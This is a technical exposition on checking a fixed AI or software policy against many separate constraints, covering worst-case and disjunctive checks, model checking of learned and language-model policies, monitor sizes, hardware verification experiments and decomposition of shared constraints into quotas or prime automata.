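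Some researchers build this split into their definitions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, study AI agents that must satisfy several constraints in an environment known only to belong to some set. For each constraint, they require the lowest expected total over the whole set to reach that constraint's bound. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, study several agents that each plan as if they were alone. They solve one worst-case Markov decision process per agent to find what fraction of its expected reward every agent is sure to keep when all of them act at once.

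But the worst cases for different constraints may come from different behaviours. Suppose the fixed policy hands a task to an outside service, which picks one of the three actions in the table. The lowest probability of reaching A's goal is 0, when the service picks action 2. The lowest probability of reaching B's goal is also 0, when it picks action 1. No behaviour produces both zeros. The sum of the two probabilities, which is the expected number of goals reached, is at least 0.6 whatever the service does.

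The two minima alone don't determine the smallest sum. Another service might choose between an action that reaches neither goal and one that reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8. Its separate minima are also 0 and 0, but its smallest sum is 0, unlike the first service's. By the same-results test, the separate minima therefore can't decide a constraint such as "the expected number of goals reached is at least 0.5". If the environment had no choices, adding the two probabilities would be enough.

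Searching for a policy is harder when the environment has choices too. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) study the search for one policy that meets several constraints when the model gives only a range for each probability, in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly does not exist. Graf and colleagues show that, against an opponent, the problem is PSPACE-complete for constraints on reaching or avoiding states, even when each constraint requires only that a probability be one or above zero. If the policy is fixed, the analyst needs only one worst-case calculation per constraint.

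### "Or" between thresholds

Suppose the requirement is "reach A's goal with probability at least 0.5, or reach B's goal with probability at least 0.5". If neither the system nor the environment has choices left, the two goals can be checked separately, because the requirement holds exactly when at least one check passes. With the outside service, both minimum probabilities are 0, so both separate checks fail, and we still can't tell whether the requirement holds.

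Trying the three actions one by one is not enough either. Action 1 satisfies the requirement through A's goal, action 2 through B's, and action 3 through both. But if the service chooses between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, the probabilities for the goals are 0.3 and 0.4, and the requirement fails. This can't happen with "and", because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.5 is also at least 0.5. With "or", one action may pass through A's goal and another through B's, and the averages may be too low for both goals.

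*Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) gives an even simpler example, in which an opponent sends the run to one of two targets. The constraint "reach the first target with probability at least 0.6, or the second with probability at least 0.6" holds if the opponent always picks the same target and fails if it picks each with probability 0.5. With both thresholds at 0.5, the constraint holds however the opponent mixes, although the system cannot guarantee a positive probability for either target individually.

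The same thing happens with the three actions at thresholds of 0.3 for A's goal and 0.4 for B's. Dividing A's probability by 0.6 and B's by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 1 for actions 1 and 2 and about 1.46 for action 3, so every mixture gives at least 1. If both probabilities were below their thresholds, the total would be below 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so at least one threshold always holds. The divisions weight the two probabilities, as in the certificates for a "no". An "or" of thresholds fails exactly when some behaviour of the environment breaks all of them at once, so checking it is an achievability query with the environment in the role of the policy. Baier and colleagues' certificates also cover this form.

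Conditional guarantees are a practical source of such constraints. Etessami and colleagues consider guarantees of the form "if the input satisfies its constraint with probability at least r₁, then the output satisfies another with probability at least r₂". Such a guarantee holds if the input's probability is below r₁ or the output's is at least r₂. To verify it, an analyst has to show that whoever controls the input cannot make it meet the first threshold while the output misses the second.

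It also matters who commits first. In another of Winkler and Weininger's examples, a coin toss decides whether the system or an opponent picks one of two targets, and the system wants at least one target to have a high probability of being picked. If the opponent knows the system's policy, it can choose the opposite probabilities, so each target is picked with probability 0.5. If the opponent commits first, the system can choose the target the opponent favours, which is then picked with probability at least 0.75. Checking a fixed policy against every behaviour covers the order that is worse for the system, including opponents who have read the policy.

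### What counts as fixed

For separate checks, a policy counts as fixed as long as its rule stays the same, even if it uses memory or chooses actions at random. The fair mixture of actions 1 and 3, for example, is one fixed policy with the probabilities 0.55 and 0.25. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mentions the practical objection that randomness may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. A party may therefore want to forbid randomness, but the checks work with or without it.

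Some kinds of learning are also compatible with a fixed policy. If a system adapts to a user during a run by a rule that the analyst's model includes, what it learns is part of its memory. But further training after the check replaces the rule itself, so the earlier results don't apply to the new one.

A small change to the policy after the checks can make a verdict wrong, as the scheduler from the beginning shows. Policy 2 tosses a fair coin to decide whose request goes first and serves A and B with probability 0.90 each, which is exactly what they require. Suppose that after both checks have passed, further training changes the coin so that A goes first with probability 0.6. The scheduler now serves A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 and B with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. A's verdict happens to remain correct, but B's is now wrong because 0.88 is below the required 0.90.

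A similar mistake can happen without any training after the checks, if two analysts check different versions of the system. Suppose both parties raise their requirement to 0.95. A's analyst checks a version that always sends A's request first, which serves A with probability 1. B's analyst checks one that always sends B's request first, which serves B with probability 1. Both checks pass, but each version serves the other party with probability only 0.80.

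In this case no version could satisfy both parties. Sending the batch gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90, and sending the requests one at a time gives 1 and 0.80 or 0.80 and 1, depending on the order. Each option, and therefore every mixture of them, has a sum of 1.8, but the parties' requirements now add up to 1.9. The two passes showed only that some policy satisfies A and some policy satisfies B. To avoid this mistake, the analysts have to confirm that they are checking the same policy, for example by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files that define it.

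## What separate checks cost

Once the analysts have agreed on which policy they are checking, someone has to combine it with the world model into the induced Markov chain. All the checks can use the same chain, so one person can do this for everybody. Let B be the time for building the chain, and let c₁, …, cₙ be the times that the n checks then take. One machine that does everything in turn needs

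B + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

With one machine per constraint, the checks can run at the same time once the chain is ready, and the wait falls to

B + max(c₁, …, cₙ).

The machines still do the same total work if the analysts share the chain. If each analyst builds it separately, the total rises to n·B + c₁ + … + cₙ, although the wait stays the same.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, reports how long four checks took on one neural network trained to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each year the network chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, and the bridges share one budget. Gross calculated four probabilities with the tool COOL-MC, which connects learned policies to the model checker Storm.

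| Event | Probability | States in the chain | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 |
| a bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| a bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 |
| the budget runs out | 0.000001 | 27,033 | 56.6 |

One after another, the four checks took 134.3 seconds. On four machines they would have taken 56.6 seconds, the time of the slowest.

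These times include building the chain, because COOL-MC builds a new one for each check and leaves out states that can't affect the answer. The chain for the question about poor condition is the smallest because COOL-MC can stop a run as soon as one bridge is in poor condition. Sharing one chain would probably have taken less time. A failed bridge ends the run in this model, so the chain for "a bridge fails" contains almost everything the other three questions need. Solving equations for 28,000 states also usually takes far less time than running a network with four layers of 512 neurons 28,000 times. With a shared chain, all four checks might have taken about a minute on a single machine. This is a rough estimate, since the budget check took 56.6 seconds on one occasion and 44.4 on another.

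### Turning a learned policy into a chain

If a policy is a table of actions, the formula for the induced chain can be applied directly. A neural network has no such table, so COOL-MC has to run the network in every state the policy can reach. It first feeds the starting state to the network and reads off the action. The world model gives the possible next states and their probabilities, which become transitions of the chain. COOL-MC repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

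A check needs no computation for states that the policy never reaches. A second paper by Gross (2026), also titled *COOL-MC*, applies the method to a network that orders blood platelets, which expire after about five days. The world model has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for "the blood bank runs out within 200 steps" has only 5,209, about 0.3%. The reduction depends on the policy and the model. For the bridges, the largest chain has 18% of the model's 156,579 states.

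Running the network on one state at a time also avoids a much harder problem. Many methods for verifying neural networks check whether any input in a region, such as all sensor readings close to a given one, leads to an unsafe action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that this is NP-hard even for a single decision, so the worst cases probably take exponential time in the size of the network. Running the network on one state is an ordinary calculation, but this approach works only when there are few enough states to check them all.

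Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used the same method with language models as policies. A program describes the current state in a prompt, the language model replies, and a second program extracts an action from the reply. In one task the model trades in a simplified stock market, and the constraint concerns the probability of bankruptcy. With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), that probability was 0.15. The chain had 691 states and the check took 678 seconds, about a second per state. A small network trained for the task produced a chain of 130 states, which took less than a second to check.

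A version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was far slower. On a task where an agent crosses a slippery grid, it took 15,276 seconds for 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. It did not finish the stock market task within the five-hour limit. All of these models were small and ran on one ordinary computer. Times would differ for larger models on better hardware, but each state would still need a reply from the model.

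Almost all of the 678 seconds went into the language model's replies, so B makes up nearly all of the total time. If somebody stores the chain, checking each further constraint on its 691 states should add only a fraction of a second. If every analyst queries the language model again, checking ten constraints takes nearly ten times as long as checking one.

The method requires the policy to give the same answer whenever it sees the same state. Gross and colleagues achieved this by fixing the random seeds. For a policy that chooses at random, the tool would need the probability of each action, but their software did not give them access to the language model's probabilities. When a reply contains no valid action, the program picks a default action. This default becomes part of the policy, so the verdict applies only if the deployed system uses the same one.

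Policies with memory are harder to check because the chain's states have to include what the policy remembers. A state of a language-model agent can record the task's progress, the agent's memory and the tools it has called so far (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026). A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of numbers, and rounding them is one way to make the chain finite. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the computation this takes grows exponentially with the length of the list, so rounding works only for small networks.

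A language model is an extreme case, since everything it has written so far can affect the next word. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) therefore uses the text so far as the state. Each possible next token (a word or part of a word) with a probability of at least 0.5% leads to its own state. All other tokens, and any continuation whose total probability has fallen below 0.01%, lead to a single collecting state. Texts that reach 20 tokens without ending go to another collecting state.

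They applied this to a language model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules in a text notation. Across 200 prompts, the chains averaged 13,150 states. Building a chain took 485 seconds on average and checking it took 43, so running the checks in parallel could save at most 43 of 528 seconds. Running the prompts in parallel would save more, because each prompt has its own chain. For a much smaller language model that plans manufacturing steps, Spieker and colleagues built 37,554 chains and ran seven checks on each, 262,878 in total. Each chain took less than a second.

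An evaluator who can't query the policy in every state can estimate the chain from recorded runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard, a system that does this and puts statistical bounds on the error. Collecting enough runs then accounts for most of B.

### Errors in the shared model

All the checks use the same chain, so an error in it can affect every verdict. If ten analysts each get a pass, they haven't confirmed one another's results about the real system, because the same error could make all ten wrong. Gross, for instance, made up most of the bridges' deterioration probabilities and warns readers not to rely on the absolute numbers. Correcting those probabilities could change all four results in the table.

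A formal model can also leave something out. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write the weights of small neural networks directly, without training. Six of these networks drive a taxi that must complete two jobs, and the model checker Storm calculated that all six do so with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks in a model with three jobs. Four complete all three with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job model ends as soon as the taxi completes the second job, so checking it against any number of constraints could not have revealed what the networks do afterwards.

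If the builder of the chain knows how much probability is missing, the error has a limit. Spieker and colleagues prove this for their chains of text. Suppose the constraint is about texts that the chain follows to the end. The chain gives each of these texts its correct probability, so the calculated probability p is never too high. It may be too low, because some of the texts that the chain cut off might also satisfy the constraint. If the cut-off texts have total probability d, the true value lies between p and p + d.

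In the manufacturing example, the language model trained on 70% of the data finished a valid plan with an average probability of at least 0.974, and the chains cut off the remaining 0.026. For the model trained on 15%, the average was at least 0.907, and the chains cut off 0.093. If a party requires an average of at least 0.95, the first model passes and the verdict on the second is "unknown". If the party requires 0.99, both verdicts are "unknown".

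Reducing d makes the results more precise for all constraints at once. Spieker and colleagues did this by extending the chains at the points where they had cut off the most probability. For 50 inputs to the language model trained on 70% of the data, five rounds of extension lowered the median d from 0.027 to 0.021.

### Adding monitors or multiplying them

Many constraints need a monitor, the small automaton that records what has happened so far. Suppose the chain has m states, there are n constraints, and each has a monitor with k states. A separate check works on a product with at most m·k states, so all the checks together cover at most

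n · m · k

product states. One product with all the monitors has to record every combination of monitor states, so it can have up to

m · kⁿ.

For a chain with one million states and monitors with four states, the numbers are:

| Constraints | Separate products, total | One combined product, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 4 million |
| 2 | 8 million | 16 million |
| 5 | 20 million | about 1 billion |
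| 10 | 40 million | about 1 trillion (10¹²) |

The difference in memory is even larger, because a machine that runs the separate checks one at a time can delete each product before it builds the next. Storing one probability per state takes 8 bytes, so each separate product needs 32 megabytes for its probabilities, and the combined product for ten constraints could need 8.4 terabytes.

The combined product is often smaller than this limit because many combinations never occur, and some constraints don't need a product at all. Suppose each of ten parties names some states that the system must never enter. These constraints need no monitors, so a single search through the chain can look for all the forbidden states at once. That search visits at most one million states, whereas ten separate searches may visit ten million in total. A combined check can therefore take less computation when the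 constraints need little memory.

When a party writes its constraint in temporal logic, the monitor can be much larger than the formula. Suppose a customer asks never to hear from the system on two days exactly a week apart, and each step of the chain is one day. The monitor has to record whether the system contacted the customer on each of the last seven days, which gives 2⁷ = 128 patterns. It can't merge any two patterns, because if they differ on some day, a contact exactly a week later breaks the constraint under one and may be allowed under the other. A state for "broken" brings the total to 129.

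If the forbidden gap is 28 days instead of seven, the monitor needs more than 268 million states. Each extra day adds one "next day" to the formula and doubles the number of patterns. For some formulas, the size of the monitor is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

For ten customers with the weekly constraint, ten separate monitors have 1,290 states in total. One monitor for all ten would have to distinguish up to 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, patterns. Marzari and colleagues give the size of such products as a reason exact checks of temporal-logic constraints become infeasible for large systems or long runs. Separate checks don't shrink any single monitor, but they avoid multiplying the monitors together. Some questions still need the combined product, such as the probability that several constraints all hold on the same run.

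### Unknown verdicts and early failures

An "unknown" result keeps the whole list from passing, but the other parties' verdicts remain valid. If 97 of 100 checks pass and three run out of time, 97 parties know the policy satisfies their constraints, and only those three checks need more time or a better method.

A policy that fails one check fails the whole list, so the order of the checks affects how long it takes to reject it. Suppose a party in the bridge example allows a probability of at most 0.25 that any bridge reaches poor condition. The calculated probability is 0.3616, so the policy fails. Someone who ran the quickest check first would know this after 6.5 seconds, while someone who ran the checks from slowest to quickest would need the full 134.3 seconds.

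An analyst who stops at the first failed check should run the checks in increasing order of cᵢ/pᵢ, where cᵢ is the time the analyst expects check i to take and pᵢ is the probability the analyst gives it of failing, independently of the others. Running check 1 before check 2 takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and the reverse order takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first sum is smaller exactly when c₁/p₁ is smaller than c₂/p₂. The quickest check therefore doesn't always go first. For example, a check that takes 50 seconds and has a 50% chance of failing should come before one that takes 6 seconds and has a 3% chance, because this order takes 53 seconds on average and the reverse takes 54.5.

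Stopping at the first failure leaves some parties without a verdict. This is often acceptable because someone will change the policy, and the old version's passes won't apply to the new one. In one of Gross's taxi experiments, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. The first network did this with probability 1. A language model then edited the weights, which raised the share of states where the network picks an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the fuel requirement fell to 0. After a change like this, the analysts have to build a new chain and check the whole list again. The person repairing the policy may still want to see all the failures first, to avoid fixing one and then discovering another.

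### Experiments on hardware designs

Chip designs have long lists of constraints, which allow larger comparisons of separate and joint checks. These designs usually have too many states to list, because a circuit with 1,000 bits of memory can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Checking software instead looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true at every step, and rules out every state that breaks the constraint. In a joint check, one invariant has to rule out every state that breaks any of the constraints.

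Goldberg and colleagues compared joint checks with their own kind of separate check, which assumes that all the other constraints have held so far. They gave the joint check 10 hours per design and each separate check about 0.3 hours.

| Design | Constraints tried | Joint check: unsolved | Joint check: time | Separate checks: unsolved | Separate checks: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s400 | 100 | 100 | 10 hours | 3 | 3,167 seconds |
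| 6s355 | 100 | 100 | 10 hours | 2 | 2,175 seconds |
| 6s289 | 500 | 100 | 10 hours | 3 | 2.1 hours |
| 6s403 | 500 | 0 | 717 seconds | 1 | 3,265 seconds |

On 6s400, the joint check solved no constraints in 10 hours. The separate checks solved 97 in under an hour, and the three they didn't solve took almost all of that time. Goldberg and colleagues give two reasons why joint checks can do badly. Each constraint may depend on only a small part of the circuit while the whole list depends on most of it, and a few very hard constraints can delay the easy ones.

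On 6s403 the joint check was faster, and its time fell as the list grew, from 919 seconds for 100 constraints to 828 for 200 and 717 for 500. A longer list is a stronger statement, and stronger statements can be easier to prove step by step. For example, a program might add a deposit to an account balance at each step, with the constraint that the balance is never negative. If we know only that the balance isn't negative now, it could still become negative at the next step, because the deposit might be negative. If the list also includes the constraint that deposits are never negative, we can conclude that the balance won't become negative.

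The separate checks of Goldberg and colleagues gain the same advantage from their assumption, because the balance check can rely on the deposit constraint. The reasoning is not circular even if the deposit check also relies on the balance constraint, because one of the two constraints would have to break first, and its own check would catch that.

On 6s400, however, three checks remained unsolved, so the 97 passes prove only that none of those constraints can be the first to break. They could still break after one of the unsolved three. Ordinary separate checks would have given 97 parties a final answer, but under the assumption, each answer depends on the whole list.

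The assumption saved the most time on designs with faulty constraints. On one design with 897 constraints, separate checks without the assumption left 698 unsolved after 10 hours. With it, they solved all 897 in 550 seconds and found three that can be the first to break. Without the assumption, the software has to find a run that breaks each faulty constraint, and such runs can be very long. On eight designs where every constraint was true, the assumption usually made little difference.

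Checks that share nothing can also repeat a lot of work. When one check finds a fact that is true in every reachable state of the circuit, later checks can use it. On a design with 630 true constraints, Goldberg and colleagues solved all of them in 1.9 hours by passing such facts between checks. Without this, 505 constraints were still unsolved after 10 hours. But on a design with five constraints, passing on facts raised the time from 892 seconds to 2.9 hours and left one constraint unsolved.

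Sharing facts makes parallel work harder because machines must wait for each other's results or do without them. Goldberg and colleagues checked nine of the 10,789 constraints in 6s289, chosen at random, without shared facts. The slowest took 370 seconds without the assumption and 7.7 seconds with it. If the other constraints are as easy, 10,789 machines could check all of them in seconds.

### Checking constraints in groups

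Similar constraints can also be checked in groups, which is a middle option between one joint check and fully separate checks. *MPBMC* (Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with bounded model checking, which searches for a violation within one step, then two steps, and so on. The result for each constraint is "proven", "falsified" or "undetermined", and for undetermined constraints the software reports how many steps it has searched. During the search it records combinations of values that it has ruled out, and constraints about the same part of the circuit can share these records. A badly chosen group can produce so many records that the search becomes slower than single checks. On one design, a random group produced more records than any of its constraints did alone.

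The method chooses groups with a neural network that represents the part of the circuit each constraint depends on as a list of numbers. Constraints with similar lists go into the same group, and one constraint can belong to several groups. The method tries out groups on 20 known designs and records which group helps each constraint the most. For a new design, it copies the best groups from the most similar known design. Each group gets 15 minutes per constraint, so the total time is comparable to that of single checks.

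On ten new designs, the average increase in the number of steps searched ranged from 13.61% to 430.23%. These averages seem to include only the constraints that improved, because the smallest gain listed is positive for every design, even one where only 36% of the constraints counted as affected improved. Guha Roy and colleagues report that their groups beat those of an earlier method on eight of the ten designs. That is true of the largest gain on each design, but their average gain is higher on only six, even though the earlier method's averages include constraints that got worse. All the constraints in the ten designs were still undetermined, so the gains show that the search went deeper without finding a violation, not that any constraint was settled.

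### When the total is less than the sum

The formula B + c₁ + … + cₙ gives the total computation for separate checks that share only the chain. Checking the whole list can take less, because one calculation can sometimes serve several constraints. For example, if ten parties set different thresholds for the probability of the same event, calculating that probability once decides all ten constraints.

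Different events can share a calculation too. Suppose every run ends in one of several final states, as in the scheduler example. One system of equations gives the expected number of visits to each non-final state, and these numbers determine the probability of ending in each final state, as in the linear program for achievability queries. Each party's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the final states that satisfy its constraint, so adding another constraint about how the run ends takes only a few more additions.

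When we check constraints by simulation, the number of runs we need grows much more slowly than the number of constraints. We simulate N independent runs and estimate the probability of satisfying each constraint by the share of runs that satisfy it. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of n estimates is off by that much is at most 2n·exp(−2Nε²). To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to have N ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 18,400 runs for one constraint and about 41,500 for a hundred. A hundred times as many constraints need only about 2.25 times as many runs, because we can use every run to check all of them. Simulating a separate 18,400 runs for each of the hundred constraints would take 1.84 million runs, and would give 95%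 confidence only in each estimate, not in all hundred together. The union bound doesn't require the constraints to be independent, so they may overlap or conflict.

Simulation only works for constraints that a finite run can settle, and it gives a confidence level instead of a proof. It also can't decide cases that lie exactly on a threshold. Both scheduler policies serve A with probability 0.90, which is exactly what A requires. With 18,400 runs, the estimate will probably lie between 0.89 and 0.91. The true probability could then be on either side of 0.90, so the verdict is "unknown". More runs narrow the interval, but it will normally still contain 0.90. An exact calculation on the chain gives 0.90, which passes. If A required only 0.88, the simulation would normally be enough.

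## Shared limits and comparisons between parties

Some constraints involve several parties. Suppose staff must manually override a scheduler whenever it gets stuck on a request, and they have little time for this. The parties might agree that A's and B's requests together may trigger at most 10 overrides on any run.

This is one linear-time constraint, and one check decides it. The monitor counts the overrides using 12 states, one for each total from 0 to 10 and one for "broken". A limit of L overrides needs L + 2 states, however many parties share it. Gross's check on the three bridges that share a maintenance budget was of the same kind.

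*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys planning problems with shared resources. It distinguishes budgets, which limit total use over a whole run, from limits that apply at each moment. For example, the electric cars charging in one street must never draw more power than the local network can carry. Such a limit needs no counter if the model's states already record which cars are charging.

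A joint check needs an analyst who can see both parties' overrides. If A and B want to keep their data private, or if different systems handle their requests, they may prefer one check that uses only A's overrides and another that uses only B's. For a shared limit, no such pair of checks gives the right result on every policy.

### When a constraint splits by party

Let a and b be the numbers of overrides that A and B trigger on a run. The limit allows the 66 pairs (a, b) with a + b ≤ 10. The projection of this set onto A contains every value of a that occurs in some allowed pair, which is every integer from 0 to 10, and the projection onto B is the same. The product of the two projections contains 11 × 11 = 121 pairs, and 55 of them, such as (7, 7), break the limit.

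A constraint splits by party exactly when its allowed set is the product of its projections. Let C be the allowed set and C₁ and C₂ its projections. If C = C₁ × C₂, then checking C is the same as checking that a always lies in C₁ and that b always lies in C₂. Conversely, suppose separate checks against some sets D₁ and D₂ are equivalent to checking C, so that C = D₁ × D₂. Every value in C₁ comes from a pair in C, so C₁ is contained in D₁, and likewise C₂ is contained in D₂. Therefore C₁ × C₂ is contained in D₁ × D₂, which equals C. Since C is always contained in C₁ × C₂, the two are equal.

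The same-results test confirms that better separate checks would not help with the override limit. Under a "seesaw" policy, A triggers 7 overrides and B triggers 2 on half of the runs, and the reverse happens on the other half. Under a "lockstep" policy, both trigger 7 on half of the runs and both trigger 2 on the other half. An analyst who sees only one party's results finds 7 or 2 overrides with equal probability under either policy. But the total is always 9 under the seesaw policy, while it is 14 on half of the runs under the lockstep policy.

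Pairs of numbers also leave out the order of events in a run. *Automatic Generation of Optimal Reductions of Distributions* (2018) gives the criterion for sequences of events. Each party sees only some events, and its projection of a sequence deletes the rest. A set of sequences is decomposable if it contains every sequence whose projection for each party matches that of some sequence in the set. "Serve A once, then B once" is not decomposable, because A's analyst sees one service for A, B's analyst sees one service for B, and both would see the same if B went first.

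*Synthesis of Distributed Control and Communication Schemes from Global LTL Specifications* (2011) uses a weaker property than splitting. A set of sequences is trace-closed if, along with each sequence, it contains every other sequence that looks the same to every party. Every set that splits is trace-closed, so "A before B", which is not trace-closed, does not split. Being trace-closed is not sufficient, because the override limit is trace-closed (reordering the overrides does not change their total) but does not split.

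A constraint sometimes splits into separate checks if the parties can see a few of each other's events. *On Conditional Decomposability* (2012) covers this case. For example, if B's analyst can also see when the scheduler serves A, that analyst can check that the order is "A, then B". In this small case, though, B's analyst is checking the whole constraint.

Testing whether a constraint splits can take a long time when there are many parties. For n parties and an automaton with m states, the straightforward method takes time that grows with mⁿ⁺¹ in the worst case. With 12 states, mⁿ⁺¹ is 1,728 for two parties and about 700 billion for ten.

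### Quotas

The parties can still replace the shared limit with stricter limits that can be checked separately. If A and B each get a quota of 5 overrides, passing both checks guarantees a total of at most 10. But these quotas allow only 36 of the 66 pairs of override counts that the shared limit allows, and every other division of the 10 overrides allows fewer. The seesaw policy fails these quotas, although its total never exceeds 9. It would fail under any other division too, because each party would need a quota of 7, for a total of 14.

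A policy can also fail its quotas because someone chose the wrong ones. If A never triggers more than 7 overrides and B never more than 2, the policy passes with quotas of 7 and 3 but fails with quotas of 5 and 5. Analysts can avoid this by reporting each party's maximum instead of a pass or fail result. Suitable quotas exist exactly when the maxima add up to no more than the shared limit of 10.

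Database designers have the same problem when a rule covers data stored at different sites. According to Brodsky, Kerschberg and Varas (2005), in *Optimal Constraint Decomposition for Distributed Databases*, if the sites follow local rules that together guarantee the overall rule, most updates can go ahead even when part of the network is down. For linear rules, such as limits on a sum, they show that finding the best local rules amounts to distributing a resource among the sites.

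*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) lets parties change their quotas. In its example, two air bases must together keep at least 100 planes. If each has 80 planes and a minimum of 50, each can send away 30 without asking the other. To go lower, a base must first ask the other to raise its minimum, and it may lower its own only after hearing that the other has done so. The other base can refuse. The two minimums therefore never add up to less than 100. If a message gets lost, some planes stay on the ground unnecessarily, but the rule still holds.

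With movable quotas, the scheduler could keep the seesaw policy. It starts each run with quotas of 5 and 5. On a run where A needs 7 overrides, it first lowers B's quota to 3 and then raises A's to 7. The analysts then check three constraints on every run: A stays within its current quota, B stays within its current quota, and the quotas never add up to more than 10. The third still concerns both parties, but checking it requires no override data. The model's states have to include the current quotas, which makes the chain larger.

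### Constraints that equal an "and" of simpler ones

A constraint that doesn't split by party may still be equivalent to several simpler constraints joined by "and". *Prime Languages* (Kupferman and Mosheiff, 2014) studies when this is possible for deterministic automata that read finite sequences of events. It calls an automaton composite if it accepts exactly the sequences accepted by all of several other automata, each with fewer states than the smallest automaton equivalent to it, and prime otherwise. An analyst can replace a composite monitor with several smaller ones and check them separately.

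Suppose a system ships orders in boxes of six, so the number of orders it has handled when it shuts down must be a multiple of 6. A single monitor needs six states to check this. But a number is a multiple of 6 exactly when it is a multiple of both 2 and 3, so a monitor with two states and another with three can check it together. Checking for multiples of 2,310 takes either one monitor with 2,310 states or five monitors with 28 states in total, because 2,310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11.

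The automaton for multiples of 4 is prime because every automaton with at most three states that accepts all multiples of 4 also accepts 6. By the time such an automaton has read six orders, it is in a loop of one, two or three states, and going round the loop any number of extra times brings it back to the same state. If it rejected 6, it would also reject 8 (with a loop of one or two states) or 12 (with a loop of three), which are multiples of 4. Since all these smaller automata accept 6, no combination of them can reject it. Kupferman and Mosheiff prove that the automaton for multiples of k is prime exactly when k is a power of a prime number.

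The same kind of argument shows that the 12-state monitor for the override limit is prime. Take any automaton with at most 11 states that accepts every sequence of up to 10 overrides. Reading 11 overrides by A takes it through 12 positions, including the start, so it must visit some state twice. After that, it only returns to states it had already reached within 10 overrides, all of which are accepting, so it accepts 11 overrides too. By contrast, separate quotas of 5 for two parties can be checked by two monitors with 7 states each, while a single monitor for both needs 6 × 6 + 1 = 37 states.

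Some constraints are composite but do not split by party. For example, "serve A once, then B once, and stop" needs four states. It is equivalent to requiring both "the sequence consists of zero or more repetitions of A then B" and "A occurs exactly once", which need three states each. The monitor for the repetitions must track both parties' events.

Checking a composite constraint in parts does not always take fewer states in total. In another example adapted from Kupferman and Mosheiff, a scheduler must serve A, B and C in rotation. It may serve the same party several times in a row, and it may start with A or C but not with B. One monitor with four states can check this. Three monitors with three states each can also check it. The first checks that C never comes directly after A, the second that A never comes directly after B, and the third that B never comes first or directly after C.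 Two smaller monitors are not enough, and the three have nine states in total, more than the single monitor.

### How hard it is to find the parts

No fast method is known for deciding whether an automaton is prime. Kupferman and Mosheiff's algorithm combines all the smaller automata that accept everything the original accepts, and tests whether the combination accepts anything more. There can be exponentially many of these automata, so the memory the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

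*Deciding DFA-Primality is NP-Hard* (Spenner, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard by turning any logical formula into an automaton that is prime exactly when some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies the formula. A fast test for primality would therefore give a fast method for the satisfiability problem, and no such method is known. The best known lower bound before this was NL-hardness, which even easy problems can have. The exact difficulty is still open, because there is a large gap between NP-hardness and the exponential memory that the known algorithm uses.

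In one of Spenner's examples, a small change makes a composite constraint prime. Suppose a scheduler's sequence of services may not begin with AA, BB or ABB. This constraint takes five states and is composite. It splits into two constraints of four states each, one forbidding sequences that begin with AA and the other forbidding those that begin with any number of A's, possibly none, followed by BB. If sequences may begin with BB but still not with AA or ABB, the constraint still takes five states but is prime.

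To see why, suppose a smaller automaton rejects ABB. Spenner shows that it needs one state for "anything may follow" and one for "broken", so it has at most two others. It must be in one of those two at the start, after A and after AB, so it is in the same state at two of these points. Removing the events between those two points leaves BB, B or AB, which the automaton would also reject. The new constraint allows all three. The old constraint already forbade BB, so a smaller automaton could treat ABB and BB alike without rejecting anything it should accept.

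Some cases are easier to check. *Decomposing Finite Languages* (Spenner, 2023) fully describes the prime automata that accept only finitely many sequences, and testing for them takes very little memory. Kupferman and Mosheiff have a polynomial-time test for decompositions whose parts come from merging states of the original automaton, but it misses some composite automata, including the one for "serve A once, then B once, and stop".

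Even a fast test might save little because, as Spenner points out, the decompositions in the 2026 paper use automata only slightly smaller than the original, most often by one state. Someone who wants a large saving should start with the text of the constraint, which often contains an "and" that the rewriting rules can split. If no split is found, the original monitor still gives the right verdict.

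### Comparing separately computed numbers

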